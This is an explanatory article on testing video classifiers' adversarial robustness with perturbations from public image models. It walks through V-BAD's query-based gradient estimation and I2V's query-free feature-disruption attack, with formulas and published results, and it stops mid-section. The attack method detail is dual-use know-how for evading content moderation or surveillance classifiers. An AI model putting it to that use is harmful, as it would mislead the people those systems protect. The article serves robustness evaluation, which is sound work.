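# Can attacks borrowed from public image models fairly test the adversarial robustness of video models?

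## What is being tested, and what would make the test fair?

Video classification assigns a label to a video, most often the name of the action it shows, such as bowling or writing on a board. Neural networks now do this well, but, like image classifiers, they can be fooled. Small changes to the pixel values, chosen to mislead the network, can often make it give a wrong label while a human viewer notices nothing. An attacker could use such changes to get a video past content moderation or to alter the action that a surveillance system recognises (*VCR-Bench*, a public benchmark for video classifiers; Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026). Adversarial robustness is how well a network withstands such changes.

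One way to test a video model's adversarial robustness is to attack it using an image classifier that anyone can download. The attacker works out which changes to each frame would make the image classifier mislabel it, then applies them to the video, sometimes after refining them by trial and error on the video model itself. Researchers use the results to compare attack methods, rank video models and judge defences.

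### Clips, frames and the perturbation budget

A video model is a neural network that takes a sequence of frames and outputs a label or, in the newer video-language models, text. It usually reads clips with a fixed number of frames rather than whole videos. *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) attacked video models using only image models. It took 64 consecutive frames from each video in Kinetics-400, a standard collection covering 400 human actions, and kept every other one, leaving 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, such a clip holds about 4.8 million numbers, compared with about 150,000 for a single image of that size.

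*Deep Analysis of CNN-based Spatio-temporal Representations for Action Recognition* (Chen, Panda and colleagues, 2020) describes the two common ways to choose which frames enter a clip. Uniform sampling cuts the video into equal segments and takes one frame from each, while dense sampling takes a run of neighbouring frames. Because a dense clip covers only part of the video, testers often feed in several clips and combine the predictions. On a half-size version of Kinetics, using ten clips per video raised the accuracy of densely sampled models by 6 to 15% but took ten times the computation.

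Sampling affects how accurate the model is before any attack and determines which of the attacker's changes reach the network. A perturbation on frame 17 does nothing if the model skips that frame. When the tester combines predictions from several clips, the attacker also has to change the combined prediction, not just the prediction for one clip.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the model err. The usual way to define "small" is to cap the change to each value separately. If x is the original clip, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the attacker may submit any clip x′ in the set

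S(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 }

where i runs over every colour value of every pixel in every frame. The number ε is the perturbation budget. At ε = 8/255, a common setting, each value can move by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The cap applies to the largest single change and not to the total, so the attacker may spend the full budget on all 4.8 million values at once.

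*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a leaderboard for image classifiers, uses attack budgets small enough that no allowed change should alter an image's true label. The budget for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, is 4/255. Croce and colleagues concede that resisting such small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

### Counting successes

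An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the model must give the wrong label the attacker chose in advance.

Suppose a tester has 100 videos and the model labels 80 of them correctly before the attack. That is its clean accuracy, 80%. An untargeted attack then makes the model mislabel 60 of those 80. The attack success rate is 60/80, or 75%. Robust accuracy, the share of all test videos that the model still labels correctly under attack, is 20/100, or 20%. As long as the attacker leaves alone the videos that the model already gets wrong, one equation links the figures:

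robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Here 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. This relationship may not hold for a targeted attack, because the attack fails if the model gives the video an incorrect label other than the target, but the model has still misclassified the video.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate can give quite different impressions of the same models. In the tests by Plinskiy and colleagues, VideoMAEv2, a transformer with extensive pretraining, and TSM, an older and simpler network, both finished with a robust accuracy of about 28.5%. Yet the attacks succeeded 66% of the time against VideoMAEv2 and only 55% against TSM, because VideoMAEv2 started from a clean accuracy of 84%, compared with 63% for TSM. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, a study of black-box attacks on image models, prefer the success rate because robust accuracy combines a model's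 resistance to attack with its original accuracy. Someone choosing a model to deploy may well prefer robust accuracy because it reflects both.

Researchers also compute the success rate in different ways. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of misclassified adversarial inputs by the total number of adversarial inputs. It starts from inputs that the model classifies correctly, which gives 75% in the example. If the formula is carelessly applied to all 100 videos, the 20 that the model already got wrong also count as successes, and the rate becomes 80%. Djilani and colleagues count every changed prediction, even if the original was wrong. If 10 of the 20 mislabelled videos move from one wrong label to another, their formula gives 70%. The attack, model and videos are the same in all three cases. Counting only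 videos that were first labelled correctly, as Plinskiy and colleagues do, at least keeps the model's ordinary mistakes out of the attack's success rate.

### What the attacker knows

The model under attack is the victim model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's weights and can compute gradients: for each of the millions of input values, how much the model's error (its loss, L) would grow if that value rose a little. The basic method moves every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss, pulls the result back inside S(x), and repeats, often ten or twenty times:

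xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where y is the correct label. Few real attackers have this much access. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

A black-box attacker doesn't have the victim model's weights. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the victim and learns from its outputs. If the victim returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker has to search along the boundary between labels, which gives less information per query.

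A transfer attack does not query the victim beforehand. The attacker runs a white-box attack on a surrogate model, a network he has full access to, and sends the result to the victim, hoping it will fool both. This often fails. When Wang and colleagues ran the basic iterative attack on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, it fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time. The same images fooled Inception-v3, another convolutional network, 17.7% of the time, and ViT, a transformer, 7.5%. With the same surrogate and budget, a more elaborate method called GRA fooled Inception-v3 81.9% of the time and ViT 46.3%. The victims were the same in both tests, so a transfer success rate depends on the attack as well as the victim. NIST names the victim's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as two main factors behind transfer. In image-to-video transfer, the surrogate is an image model and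 the victim is a video model.

Hybrid attacks use both a surrogate and queries. Some take a starting point or a narrower search space from the surrogate, as V-BAD does (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*). Others use queries to make the surrogate behave more like the victim.

These labels describe technique, but two attackers who use the same technique may know very different amounts. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, therefore sorts attackers along four axes according to what is available to them.

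| Axis | Levels, from least to most help for the attacker |
|---|---|
| Query access | none before the final input; interactive queries |
| Detail of feedback | label only; scores for the top few labels; scores for all labels |
| Quality of auxiliary data | no overlap with the victim's training data; partial overlap; complete overlap |
| Quantity of auxiliary data | too little to train a useful model; enough to train one |

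An attacker may lack query access. For example, someone who writes malware to get past a company's filter may have no way to test it on that filter first. Where access exists, fees, rate limits or the fear of raising suspicion can restrict it. Auxiliary data means the examples the attacker starts with, and its quality depends on how closely their content or labels match the distribution of the victim's training data.

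A downloaded model is hard to place in this scheme because its user may have no data and still benefit from the images it was trained on. Suya and colleagues therefore add the existence of pretrained models as a further axis, subordinate to the other four. They rate the data quantity of an attacker who relies only on such a model as zero, and base the quality rating on the model's training data. They keep the axis separate because good public models are a by-product of progress elsewhere in machine learning. Such models are plentiful for images, but an attacker in another domain, particularly a security-critical one, may find none to download.

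For attacks on video, this extra axis is the most important one. ImageNet labels are mostly objects and Kinetics labels are actions, but video frames look much like photographs, so "partial overlap" seems the right level for an ImageNet classifier aimed at a Kinetics model. Even that may understate how close the two are, because many video models begin their training from ImageNet weights. Among the designs that Chen and colleagues compare, TSN and TAM load such weights directly, and I3D expands two-dimensional image filters into three-dimensional ones. Surrogate and victim can thus be related through shared weights or architecture, which the four axes do not cover, as well as through similar data.

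### Three meanings of "fair"

When researchers call a robustness test fair, they may have any of three things in mind.

A fair test may mean one that is fair between attack methods. The competing attacks then target the same victim model on the same videos with the same budget, and the attackers start with the same knowledge. Suya and colleagues found papers that compared a new attack with older ones designed for attackers who knew less, and showed that the new attack may no longer be better once the older one can use the same knowledge.

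A fair comparison of video models must not make one model easier to fool for reasons unrelated to its robustness. One such reason is similarity to the surrogate, and another is a difference in input. Input differences can change results even without an attack. *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* (2025), a benchmark of small vision-language models, reports that the ranking changes when every model receives the same frames. In *Meta-Video* (2026), another benchmark for video understanding, changing only the software that decodes the video altered the scores, though not the overall order.

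In the remaining sense, a test is fair if it is valid, meaning that its score measures the model's robustness at all. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses "construct validity", a term from psychological testing, for the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Only about 53% of the 445 language-model benchmarks it reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity.

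Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in an allowed set. Nobody can check every perturbation for a network of realistic size, so testers run attacks and measure the share of inputs still classified correctly, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the model still classifies 20 of 100 videos correctly after an attack, its robust accuracy on those videos is at most 20%, and it may be much lower if the attack was weak.

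Validity also depends on what the tester claims. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends stating a threat model (the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities), because a claim of robustness is often impossible to refute without one. Image-to-video transfer attacks can test the claim that a model resists attackers who have a public image classifier but cannot query the model, though the unqualified claim that the model is robust is much harder to test with them.

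An invented example shows how the three meanings differ. Video models A and B each label 80 of 100 videos correctly. A started training from the weights of one public image model, and B from the weights of another. A tester tries two transfer attacks, P and Q, and then a white-box attack, all untargeted and with the same budget.

| Attack | Surrogate | Videos fooled on A (of 80) | Videos fooled on B (of 80) |
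|---|---|---|---|
| P | A's image model | 60 | 24 |
| Q | A's image model | 48 | 16 |
| P | B's image model | 20 | 56 |
| White-box | none | 79 | 79 |

The first two rows compare P with Q fairly, and P does better against both victims, at least with this surrogate. But these rows can't show whether A or B is more robust. B looks much more robust in the first two rows and A looks more robust in the third, because each attack works best against the victim related to its surrogate.

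If the tester notices this and averages P over both surrogates, the attack success rate is 50% for both A and B, and neither model is penalized more than the other for its ancestry. But the average still greatly overstates their robustness. It implies a robust accuracy of 40%, while the white-box attack reduces each model's accuracy to 1%.

The white-box attack gives the tightest bound in the table and treats A and B alike. It would be unfair to compare its row with P's rows and conclude that the white-box attack is the better method, because whoever ran P never saw the victims' weights.

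## How does a query attack use an image model as its first guess?

A video has millions of pixel values, so a query attack is slow unless the attacker has some idea which changes to try. V-BAD, which Jiang and colleagues presented as the first black-box attack framework for video models, gets its first guess from public image models, which supply a pattern of small changes for every frame. It then queries the video model to determine, region by region, whether to add or subtract the pattern.

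### Estimating a gradient from scores

Let J(x) be the adversarial loss, which the attacker computes from the victim's output and tries to lower. In an untargeted attack, J is minus the ordinary loss L, so lowering J makes the model more wrong. In a targeted attack, J is the loss against the target label. The attacker wants to know g, the gradient of J at the current clip.

The obvious way to find g is to raise one value slightly, query the model, note how J changes, and repeat for every other value. For Inception-v3, whose input has 268,203 values, this takes 268,204 queries per gradient (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018, *Prior Convictions*). A 32-frame clip of the size described earlier has 4,816,896 values, so one gradient would take about 4.8 million queries, and an attack needs many gradients.

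A poor estimate of the gradient is enough, though. In one experiment in *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues used the correct sign of the gradient for a random 20% of an image's values and chose the rest at random, so about 60% of the signs were right. A single step of size 0.05 in that direction fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

Natural evolution strategies, or NES, is a way to get such a rough estimate cheaply. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used it against image classifiers. The attacker draws a random direction δ, with one independent normally distributed number for every input value, and queries the victim twice, a small distance σ forwards and backwards along δ. With n queries, and so n/2 directions, the estimate is

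ĝ = (1/nσ) · Σₖ [ J(x + σδₖ) − J(x − σδₖ) ] δₖ

For small σ, the bracketed term is close to 2σ(δₖ · g), so the sum weights each random direction δₖ by how far the gradient g points along it. The average approaches g as the number of directions grows.

With few directions, the gradient estimate is very noisy. The usual measure of its quality is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. With q random directions in D dimensions, where q is much smaller than D, the similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(q/D). For 24 directions and 4.8 million dimensions, that is about 0.002.

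*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas et al.) showed that NES is close to the best possible method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Doing better takes a prior, which is advance information about where the gradient is likely to point. One of the paper's priors is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so an attack can use one number for a whole tile of the image. V-BAD also groups neighbouring pixels, but it gets the pattern inside each group from an image model.

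### V-BAD step by step

Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only the victim model's top label and that label's probability. The attacker may make at most 300,000 queries per video and change each pixel value by at most 0.05, or roughly 13/255. Each step of the attack has four parts.

**The image model supplies a pattern.** The attacker runs each frame of the current clip through a network trained on ImageNet and reads off the features, the numbers in one of its inner layers. He then computes how each pixel value would have to change to bring these features closer to a chosen set of target features. In a targeted attack, the target features come from the matching frame of a video that already has the target label. In an untargeted attack they are random noise. Only the sign of each change is kept:

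h = sign( ∇ₓ (1/N) Σₙ ‖ bₙ ∘ F(xₙ) − bₙ ∘ rₙ ‖² )

Here N is the number of frames, F(xₙ) is the feature map of frame n, rₙ is the target feature map, and ∘ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask bₙ consists of random zeros and ones, so each step uses a different random part of the features, which keeps the attack from repeatedly using one bad pattern. The result h, which the paper calls a tentative perturbation, holds +1 or −1 for each of the 4.8 million values. The full version of V-BAD averages the patterns from three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169). Computing h needs no queries to the victim model.

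**The attacker cuts the pattern into patches.** V-BAD divides each frame into an 8 by 8 grid. If frames are 224 by 224 pixels, each patch covers 28 by 28 pixels in three colour channels, or 2,352 values. A video of 32 frames then has M = 2,048 patches. For each patch m, the attacker keeps the part of h inside the patch, sets every other value to zero, and scales the result to length 1 to get the direction uₘ.

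**Queries find a weight for each patch.** The attacker now looks for 2,048 weights v₁, …, v_M instead of 4.8 million pixel changes. He uses NES, drawing each random direction δ in the space of weights. Each trial clip is x + σ Σₘ δₘuₘ, which strengthens or weakens each patch's pattern as a block. V-BAD uses 48 queries for each gradient estimate, in 24 pairs that step forward and backward along the same direction.

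**The attacker takes a projected gradient step.** He multiplies each patch direction by its weight, adds them up, and moves the clip:

ĝ = Σₘ vₘuₘ

x ← Π( x − α · sign(ĝ) )

This is the white-box step from earlier, with ĝ in place of the true gradient. Π denotes the clipping, and the minus sign is there because the attacker is lowering J. The attacker then runs the image models again on the changed clip and repeats the procedure.

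The sign function in this step has a consequence that is easy to miss. Inside a patch, every value of ĝ is the borrowed pattern times the same weight, so once the sizes are gone, only the weight's sign matters. Each step thus comes down to 2,048 choices between adding and subtracting a ready-made pattern. (The paper's pseudocode for the targeted attack leaves out the sign function, and there the sizes of the weights count too.)

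Targeted attacks need another technique because the attacker sees the target label's probability only when that label ranks first. V-BAD therefore starts from a video of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original, shrinking the permitted distance from 1 to 0.05 while keeping the target label first. Ilyas and colleagues devised this scheme for images in their work on limited queries, where it took a median of 49,624 queries, compared with 11,550 for an attacker who could see the probabilities of all labels. The trial steps must also be much smaller in V-BAD's targeted version (σ = 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻³), since a large step could move the target label out of first place.

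### Why the result estimates a projection

Suppose for a moment that the attacker could find the weights exactly. The weight of patch m is the rate at which J changes as the clip moves along uₘ. By the chain rule, this rate is uₘ · g, so

ĝ = Σₘ (uₘ · g) uₘ

The patches don't overlap, so their directions are perpendicular, and each direction has length 1. The sum is therefore the projection of g onto the subspace they span. This projection is the closest vector to the true gradient that the attacker can build from the patch patterns.

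The projection also never points the wrong way. Its product with the gradient is

ĝ · g = Σₘ (uₘ · g)²

and a sum of squares can't be negative. Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, prove the same property for a broader family of methods that combine random search with gradients borrowed from elsewhere. However unreliable the borrowed gradients, the average estimate still lowers the loss.

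The weights V-BAD estimates in practice are far from exact, because NES uses only 24 random directions to estimate 2,048 weights. The √(q/D) rule gives a cosine similarity of only about √(24/2,048), or 0.11, between the estimate and the projection. V-BAD also gives NES the rank order of the losses instead of their values, which distorts the sizes of the weights a little more.

The 0.11 is much higher than the 0.002 that the same 48 queries would give in the full space, but the projection loses whatever part of the gradient lies outside the subspace. If the patch patterns were random, the projection would have a cosine similarity with the gradient of about √(2,048/4,816,896), or 0.021. Multiplying 0.021 by 0.11 gives 0.002 again, so cutting a random pattern into patches gains nothing on average. V-BAD can therefore do better than blind search only if its patterns raise the projection's similarity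 with the gradient above the 0.021 expected by chance. Maheswaranathan and colleagues derive the same threshold, √(k/n) for a subspace of k dimensions in a space of n.

### How many queries the image model saves

Jiang and colleagues tested this by changing the source of the pattern while keeping the patches and the NES estimates the same. They used one video from each of 20 randomly chosen categories of UCF-101, a collection of YouTube clips showing 101 kinds of action. In the "static" pattern, every value is +1, and in the "random" pattern, coin flips set the signs.

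| Source of the pattern | Success rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 70% | 51,786 | 126,250 |
| Random | 95% | 107,499 | 117,124 |
| One image model | 100% | 57,361 | 57,361 |
| Three image models | 100% | 49,797 | 49,797 |

The third column holds the paper's own averages, which leave out failed attacks. On these figures, the static pattern looks cheaper than one image model and costs half as much as the random pattern. But the static attack failed on six of the 20 videos, after the attacker had spent the full 300,000 queries on each. The last column counts those queries as well:

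average over all videos = success rate × average over successes + failure rate × query limit

This gives about 126,000 for the static pattern (0.70 × 51,786 + 0.30 × 300,000) and about 117,000 for the random pattern (0.95 × 107,499 + 0.05 × 300,000), so the static pattern moves from second place to last.

The correction matters because an average over successes leaves out the hard videos that an attack fails to break. An attack that also breaks those videos, at 200,000 queries each, gets a worse average even though it succeeds more often. *Prior Convictions* shows the same problem with images. One of its new attacks averaged 1,781 queries against 1,735 for NES, but it failed on 11.6% of images and NES on 22.2%. On the images that NES broke, the new attack averaged only 1,214. Comparing attacks on the same inputs is cleaner than correcting for failures, but it requires a query count for every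 input, while the correction can be calculated from two published figures.

The number of queries counted for a failed attack depends on the query limit. *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (2023), which reran V-BAD alongside other attacks, allowed only 15,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 30,000 for a targeted one, and counted any attack that needed more as a failure. All four averages over successful attacks in the table exceed both limits, so under either limit the success rates would fall and the corrected averages would change.

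With 20 videos, a single failure can raise the average by up to 15,000 queries. The static and random patterns differ by only 9,000, so they are probably about equally bad. The gap of 7,600 between one image model and three is also too small to show a reliable difference. The evidence that using an image model saves queries is much stronger. Even if the attack with one image model had failed on three of the 20 videos, its corrected average would have been about 94,000, still well below the random pattern's 117,000.

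V-BAD's static pattern is based on the idea that neighbouring pixels should change in the same way, and its results suggest that this idea alone is not enough here. Jiang and colleagues think the static attack gets stuck because its directions never change, whereas the random and borrowed patterns are new at every step.

Two further tests kept the three image models but changed another part of the attack. When the attacker assigned values to patches at random, scattering each patch across the clip, all attacks still succeeded but needed an average of 77,881 queries. Keeping neighbouring pixels together therefore reduced the number of queries by 36%, presumably because the borrowed pattern is locally coherent and scattering breaks it up. When finite differences (nudging one weight at a time) replaced NES, the published average rose only to 61,585 queries, but the success rate fell to 70%.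 Counting the queries used in failed attacks raises that average to about 133,000, so the advantage of NES is far larger than the 20% the paper reports.

### A first guess that points the wrong way

The ablation shows that the image model helps, and gradient measurements show how. Jiang and colleagues took 50 videos from UCF-101, ran the attacks 20 times, and compared each pattern with the victim model's true gradient, which they could compute because they had its weights.

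| Direction | Average cosine similarity with the true gradient |
|---|---|
| Static pattern | 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Random pattern | −0.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pattern from the image models | −2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| V-BAD's direction after refinement | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |

Before refinement, the borrowed pattern points very slightly in the wrong direction, so following it would, on average, make the victim model a little more confident in the right answer. After 48 queries, the pattern's similarity to the direction the attack needs is positive and 17 times as large in magnitude.

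Jiang and colleagues suggest that the negative sign may reflect a "huge gap" between image and video models. Whatever its cause, it does the attack no harm, because a patch weight can be negative. Replacing a patch direction uₘ by its opposite also reverses the sign of its weight, and the product stays the same:

(−uₘ · g)(−uₘ) = (uₘ · g) uₘ

A pattern and its exact opposite therefore span the same subspace and lead to the same projection. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses the same fact in an attack on image classifiers. If the surrogate's gradient has a negative similarity with the victim's, the attacker reverses its sign.

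V-BAD can go further by flipping some patches and leaving others alone. In a clip with only two patches, the true gradient, scaled to length 1, might have a component of 0.03 along the first patch's pattern, u₁, and −0.04 along the second's, u₂. The uncut pattern, (u₁ + u₂)/√2, then has a similarity of (0.03 − 0.04)/√2, or −0.007, with the gradient. With exact weights, the refined direction is 0.03u₁ − 0.04u₂, and its similarity is √(0.03² + 0.04²), or 0.05, because the two patches' contributions no longer cancel. Far more cancelling is possible with 2,048 patches, so the uncut pattern's similarity is almost no guide to how useful its pieces are.

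On these averages, the borrowed pattern is worthless as a single direction. A random direction in 4.8 million dimensions typically has a similarity of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ with the gradient, positive or negative, which is larger than the borrowed pattern's 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. Cheng and colleagues derive that a borrowed direction is no better than a random one when its squared similarity falls to about 1/D, where D is the number of dimensions, and their method then ignores it.

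The same pattern does better than chance as a source of patches. If 24 random directions recover the projection with a similarity of 0.11, a final similarity of 0.0047 means that the projection has a similarity of about 0.043 with the gradient, compared with 0.021 for a random subspace of that size. This estimate is rough because it assumes frames of 224 by 224 pixels and works from averages. However, for plain NES on individual pixels with 96 queries per estimate, the same rule predicts a similarity of 0.0032, close to the 0.0030 that Jiang and colleagues measured.

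Some of the gain may not come from the image models. A variant with static signs and scattered patches reached 0.0035 without an image model, and V-BAD's refined direction is only about a third better. The static pattern also did poorly on query counts in the ablation, which suggests that using fresh directions at each step matters as well as the quality of each estimate.

A similarity of 0.0047 is still tiny. If all the gradient's values were equal in magnitude, it would mean getting about 50.2% of the signs right, compared with 60% in the one-step experiment on images. The attack works anyway because each step changes millions of values at once, so a slight surplus of correct signs adds up, and because the attack takes many steps. At 48 queries per estimate, the average of 49,797 queries allows about a thousand steps.

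### What the image model contributes

The image model contributes the arrangement of plus and minus signs within each patch. The victim's outputs determine everything else, including whether to use the pattern or its opposite. The weights start at zero in every step, and the attacker never adds the uncorrected pattern to the clip, so the first guess is only about which directions are worth trying. Two descriptions of the method are therefore misleading if taken literally. Jiang and colleagues call the borrowed perturbation a good initialisation, and Li, Aich and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, say that V-BAD generates initial perturbations and then updates them through queries.

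*Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets V-BAD's lower query counts as a sign that image and video models have similar intermediate features. The comparison with random signs supports a weaker claim, that the image model's gradient partly matches the video model's at the scale of a 28-pixel square, up to a change of sign. The measurements don't support the stronger claim that the two models respond similarly to a whole clip.

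Experiments on images suggest that how much a borrowed gradient helps depends on the victim model and changes over the course of an attack. Cheng and colleagues used the gradient of one surrogate, ResNet-152, to guide a random-search attack on three image classifiers. Success rates were nearly the same with and without the surrogate, so averages over successful attacks can be safely compared here.

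| Victim | Average queries without surrogate | Average queries with surrogate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 43% |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 56% |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 61% |

The surrogate saved the most queries against ResNet-50, which belongs to the same model family. Against Inception-v3, Cheng and colleagues also tracked the surrogate's gradient through the attack, and found it useful at the beginning but less so with each step. Their method therefore keeps measuring how similar the surrogate's gradient is to the target's, and relies less on the surrogate as that similarity falls. V-BAD has no such control. It recomputes the pattern at every step, but searches only among the directions that the image models supply.

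According to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), many query attacks that use prior information still need either a surrogate model whose perturbations transfer to the target or extra training to build the prior.

Some query attacks on video models use priors that need no image model. *Motion-Excited Sampler* (2020) warps random noise along the movement in the clip, so that pixels that move together get the same noise. Li and colleagues draw one frame of noise and shift, rotate or stretch it from frame to frame. Each frame's transformation takes six numbers to describe, so for a 32-frame clip of the size used above, the attack searches over about 150,700 numbers instead of 4.8 million. These attacks also save queries, so a low query count alone can't show that an image model's features helped. Showing that requires a control like the random-sign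 run in V-BAD's ablation, which keeps the patches and the estimator the same and changes only the source of the pattern.

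## How can an image model fool a video model without any queries?

V-BAD uses queries to correct the image model's pattern before adding it to the clip, and Jiang and colleagues' gradient measurements suggest that the uncorrected pattern would do no better than a random one. Yet Wei and colleagues fooled video models in most cases using perturbations computed on image models, without any queries. Their attack, I2V ("Image to Video"), moves a frame's features as far as it can from their original values, whereas V-BAD moves them towards random noise or another video.

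### The attack, frame by frame

The attacker downloads a network trained on ImageNet, chooses one of its inner layers, and works through the clip one frame at a time:

1. He runs the clean frame through the network and stores its features at the chosen layer.
2. He adds 0.01/255 to every colour value in the frame.
3. He runs the altered frame through the network and computes the cosine similarity between its features and the stored ones.
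4. He changes the pixels in the direction that lowers this similarity, then returns to step 3, until he has made 60 such changes.
5. He cuts back every change that exceeds the budget ε.

When all the frames are ready, he puts them back in their original order and submits the clip. If g(xⁱ) stands for the features of frame xⁱ and δ for the perturbation, he is trying to solve

minimise cos( g(xⁱ + δ), g(xⁱ) ) over δ, with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value j

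where cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The tiny offset in step 2 is needed because an attack that started from the clean frame would never change the frame. The clean frame's features have a cosine similarity of 1 with themselves, which is the highest possible value, and the gradient at a maximum is zero.

The ensemble version, ENS-I2V, adds up the cosine similarities from several image models and minimises the sum:

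minimise Σₙ cos( gₙ(xⁱ + δ), gₙ(xⁱ) )

Wei and colleagues used AlexNet, ResNet-101, SqueezeNet and VGG-16. A single perturbation has to change the direction of the features in all four networks, so it should depend less on the quirks of any one of them.

I2V doesn't need a label for the video because it compares each frame only with its own clean version. The white-box step described earlier needs the correct label y to compute the loss, and an ImageNet classifier has no output for "catching or throwing baseball". I2V's objective doesn't specify where the features should end up, so the attack is untargeted.

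### A two-dimensional example

Wei and colleagues argue that turning a feature vector away from its original direction can make a classifier err because of how the last step of classification works. In that step, the network multiplies the features by a set of weights for each class and picks the class with the highest score. If the network labels the input correctly, the features usually point in much the same direction as the correct class's weights, so turning them away from their original direction also turns them away from those weights.

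Take an invented classifier with two features and two classes. The weights are (1, 1) for bowling and (1, −1) for archery, and a clean bowling clip has the features (0.8, 0.6). The bowling score is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 and the archery score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. There are two ways to turn the features by a right angle:

| Features | Cosine with clean features | Bowling score | Archery score |
|---|---|---|---|
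| Clean: (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Turned clockwise: (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| Turned anticlockwise: (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.2 | −1.4 |

Both turns sharply lower the bowling score, but only the clockwise turn changes the label. The anticlockwise turn lowers the archery score even more, so the classifier still correctly predicts bowling. I2V's objective has the same value for both turns. With 400 classes instead of two, a turn is more likely to raise some other class's score, but this is not guaranteed.

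The argument also holds only if the features keep roughly the same length, since cosine similarity ignores length. If the anticlockwise vector were ten times as long, the bowling score would be 2.0, higher than before the attack.

The example allows features to be negative, which keeps the geometry simple. I2V attacks layers that set negative values to zero, so the cosine there can't fall below 0, and the attack can achieve a right angle at most. At a right angle, no feature active in the clean frame would still be active in the attacked one. These layers are also in the middle of the network, many layers before the class scores, so the angle is less closely tied to the label than in the example.

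### What has to carry over

To fool the video model as well as the image model, the perturbation must first survive the video model's frame sampling and any resizing. The pixel changes that alter the image model's features must then also alter the video model's features. Finally, those altered features must affect the later layers, including those that combine information across frames, enough that the original label no longer scores highest.

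The attack can work even if the two models represent the frame with different numbers. Suppose a second network always gives the same scores as the first, but its features and weights are the first network's rotated 90° anticlockwise. On the clean clip, the first network's features are (0.8, 0.6) and the second's are (−0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0, which makes the networks look unrelated. Yet any change of pixels that moves the first network's features to (0.6, −0.8) moves the second's to (0.8, 0.6), and both networks then classify the clip as archery, by 1.4 to −0.2.

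Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. If two networks compute the same function, and an invertible linear map relates their features, then every attack on the input does identical harm to both. But an attack that alters the features directly may not transfer. In the example, such an attack would add (−0.2, −1.4) to the first network's features. Adding the same numbers to the second network's features gives (−0.8, −0.6), and the second network still chooses bowling, by 0.2 to −1.4. When a random rotation relates the two networks' features, the harm is as likely to reverse as to carry over, and its average size shrinks as the number of features grows. By the paper's formula, with 2,048 features the average size would be less than 2% of the original harm.

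I2V uses features to choose its changes, but it makes those changes to the input pixels, so this limit doesn't apply to it. The proof still doesn't show that I2V should work, because it assumes two networks that compute the same function, and an ImageNet classifier and a Kinetics classifier don't even have the same labels.

### How often it worked

Wei and colleagues tested I2V on six video models, built by combining each of three designs (Non-local, SlowFast and TPN) with a 3D ResNet of either 50 or 101 layers. They took one video per class, using only videos that all six models labelled correctly, which gave 400 videos for Kinetics-400 and 101 for UCF-101. With a budget of 16/255, the attack using an ensemble of four image networks had an average success rate of 77.88% on Kinetics-400 and 65.68% on UCF-101. With ResNet-101 alone, the averages were 75% and 62%, so the other three networks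 added only three or four percentage points.

These averages showed that image-to-video transfer was possible, but they are best read as a historical result. The perturbation budget is twice the common 8/255 and four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet. All six victim models are convolutional networks with closely related backbones, whereas the benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues now includes 30 video classifiers, including transformers. The results behind the averages also differ greatly between pairs of surrogate and victim models.

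### The evidence for shared features

Wei and colleagues attribute the transfer to similarities between the features of image and video models, and they offer several kinds of evidence for this.

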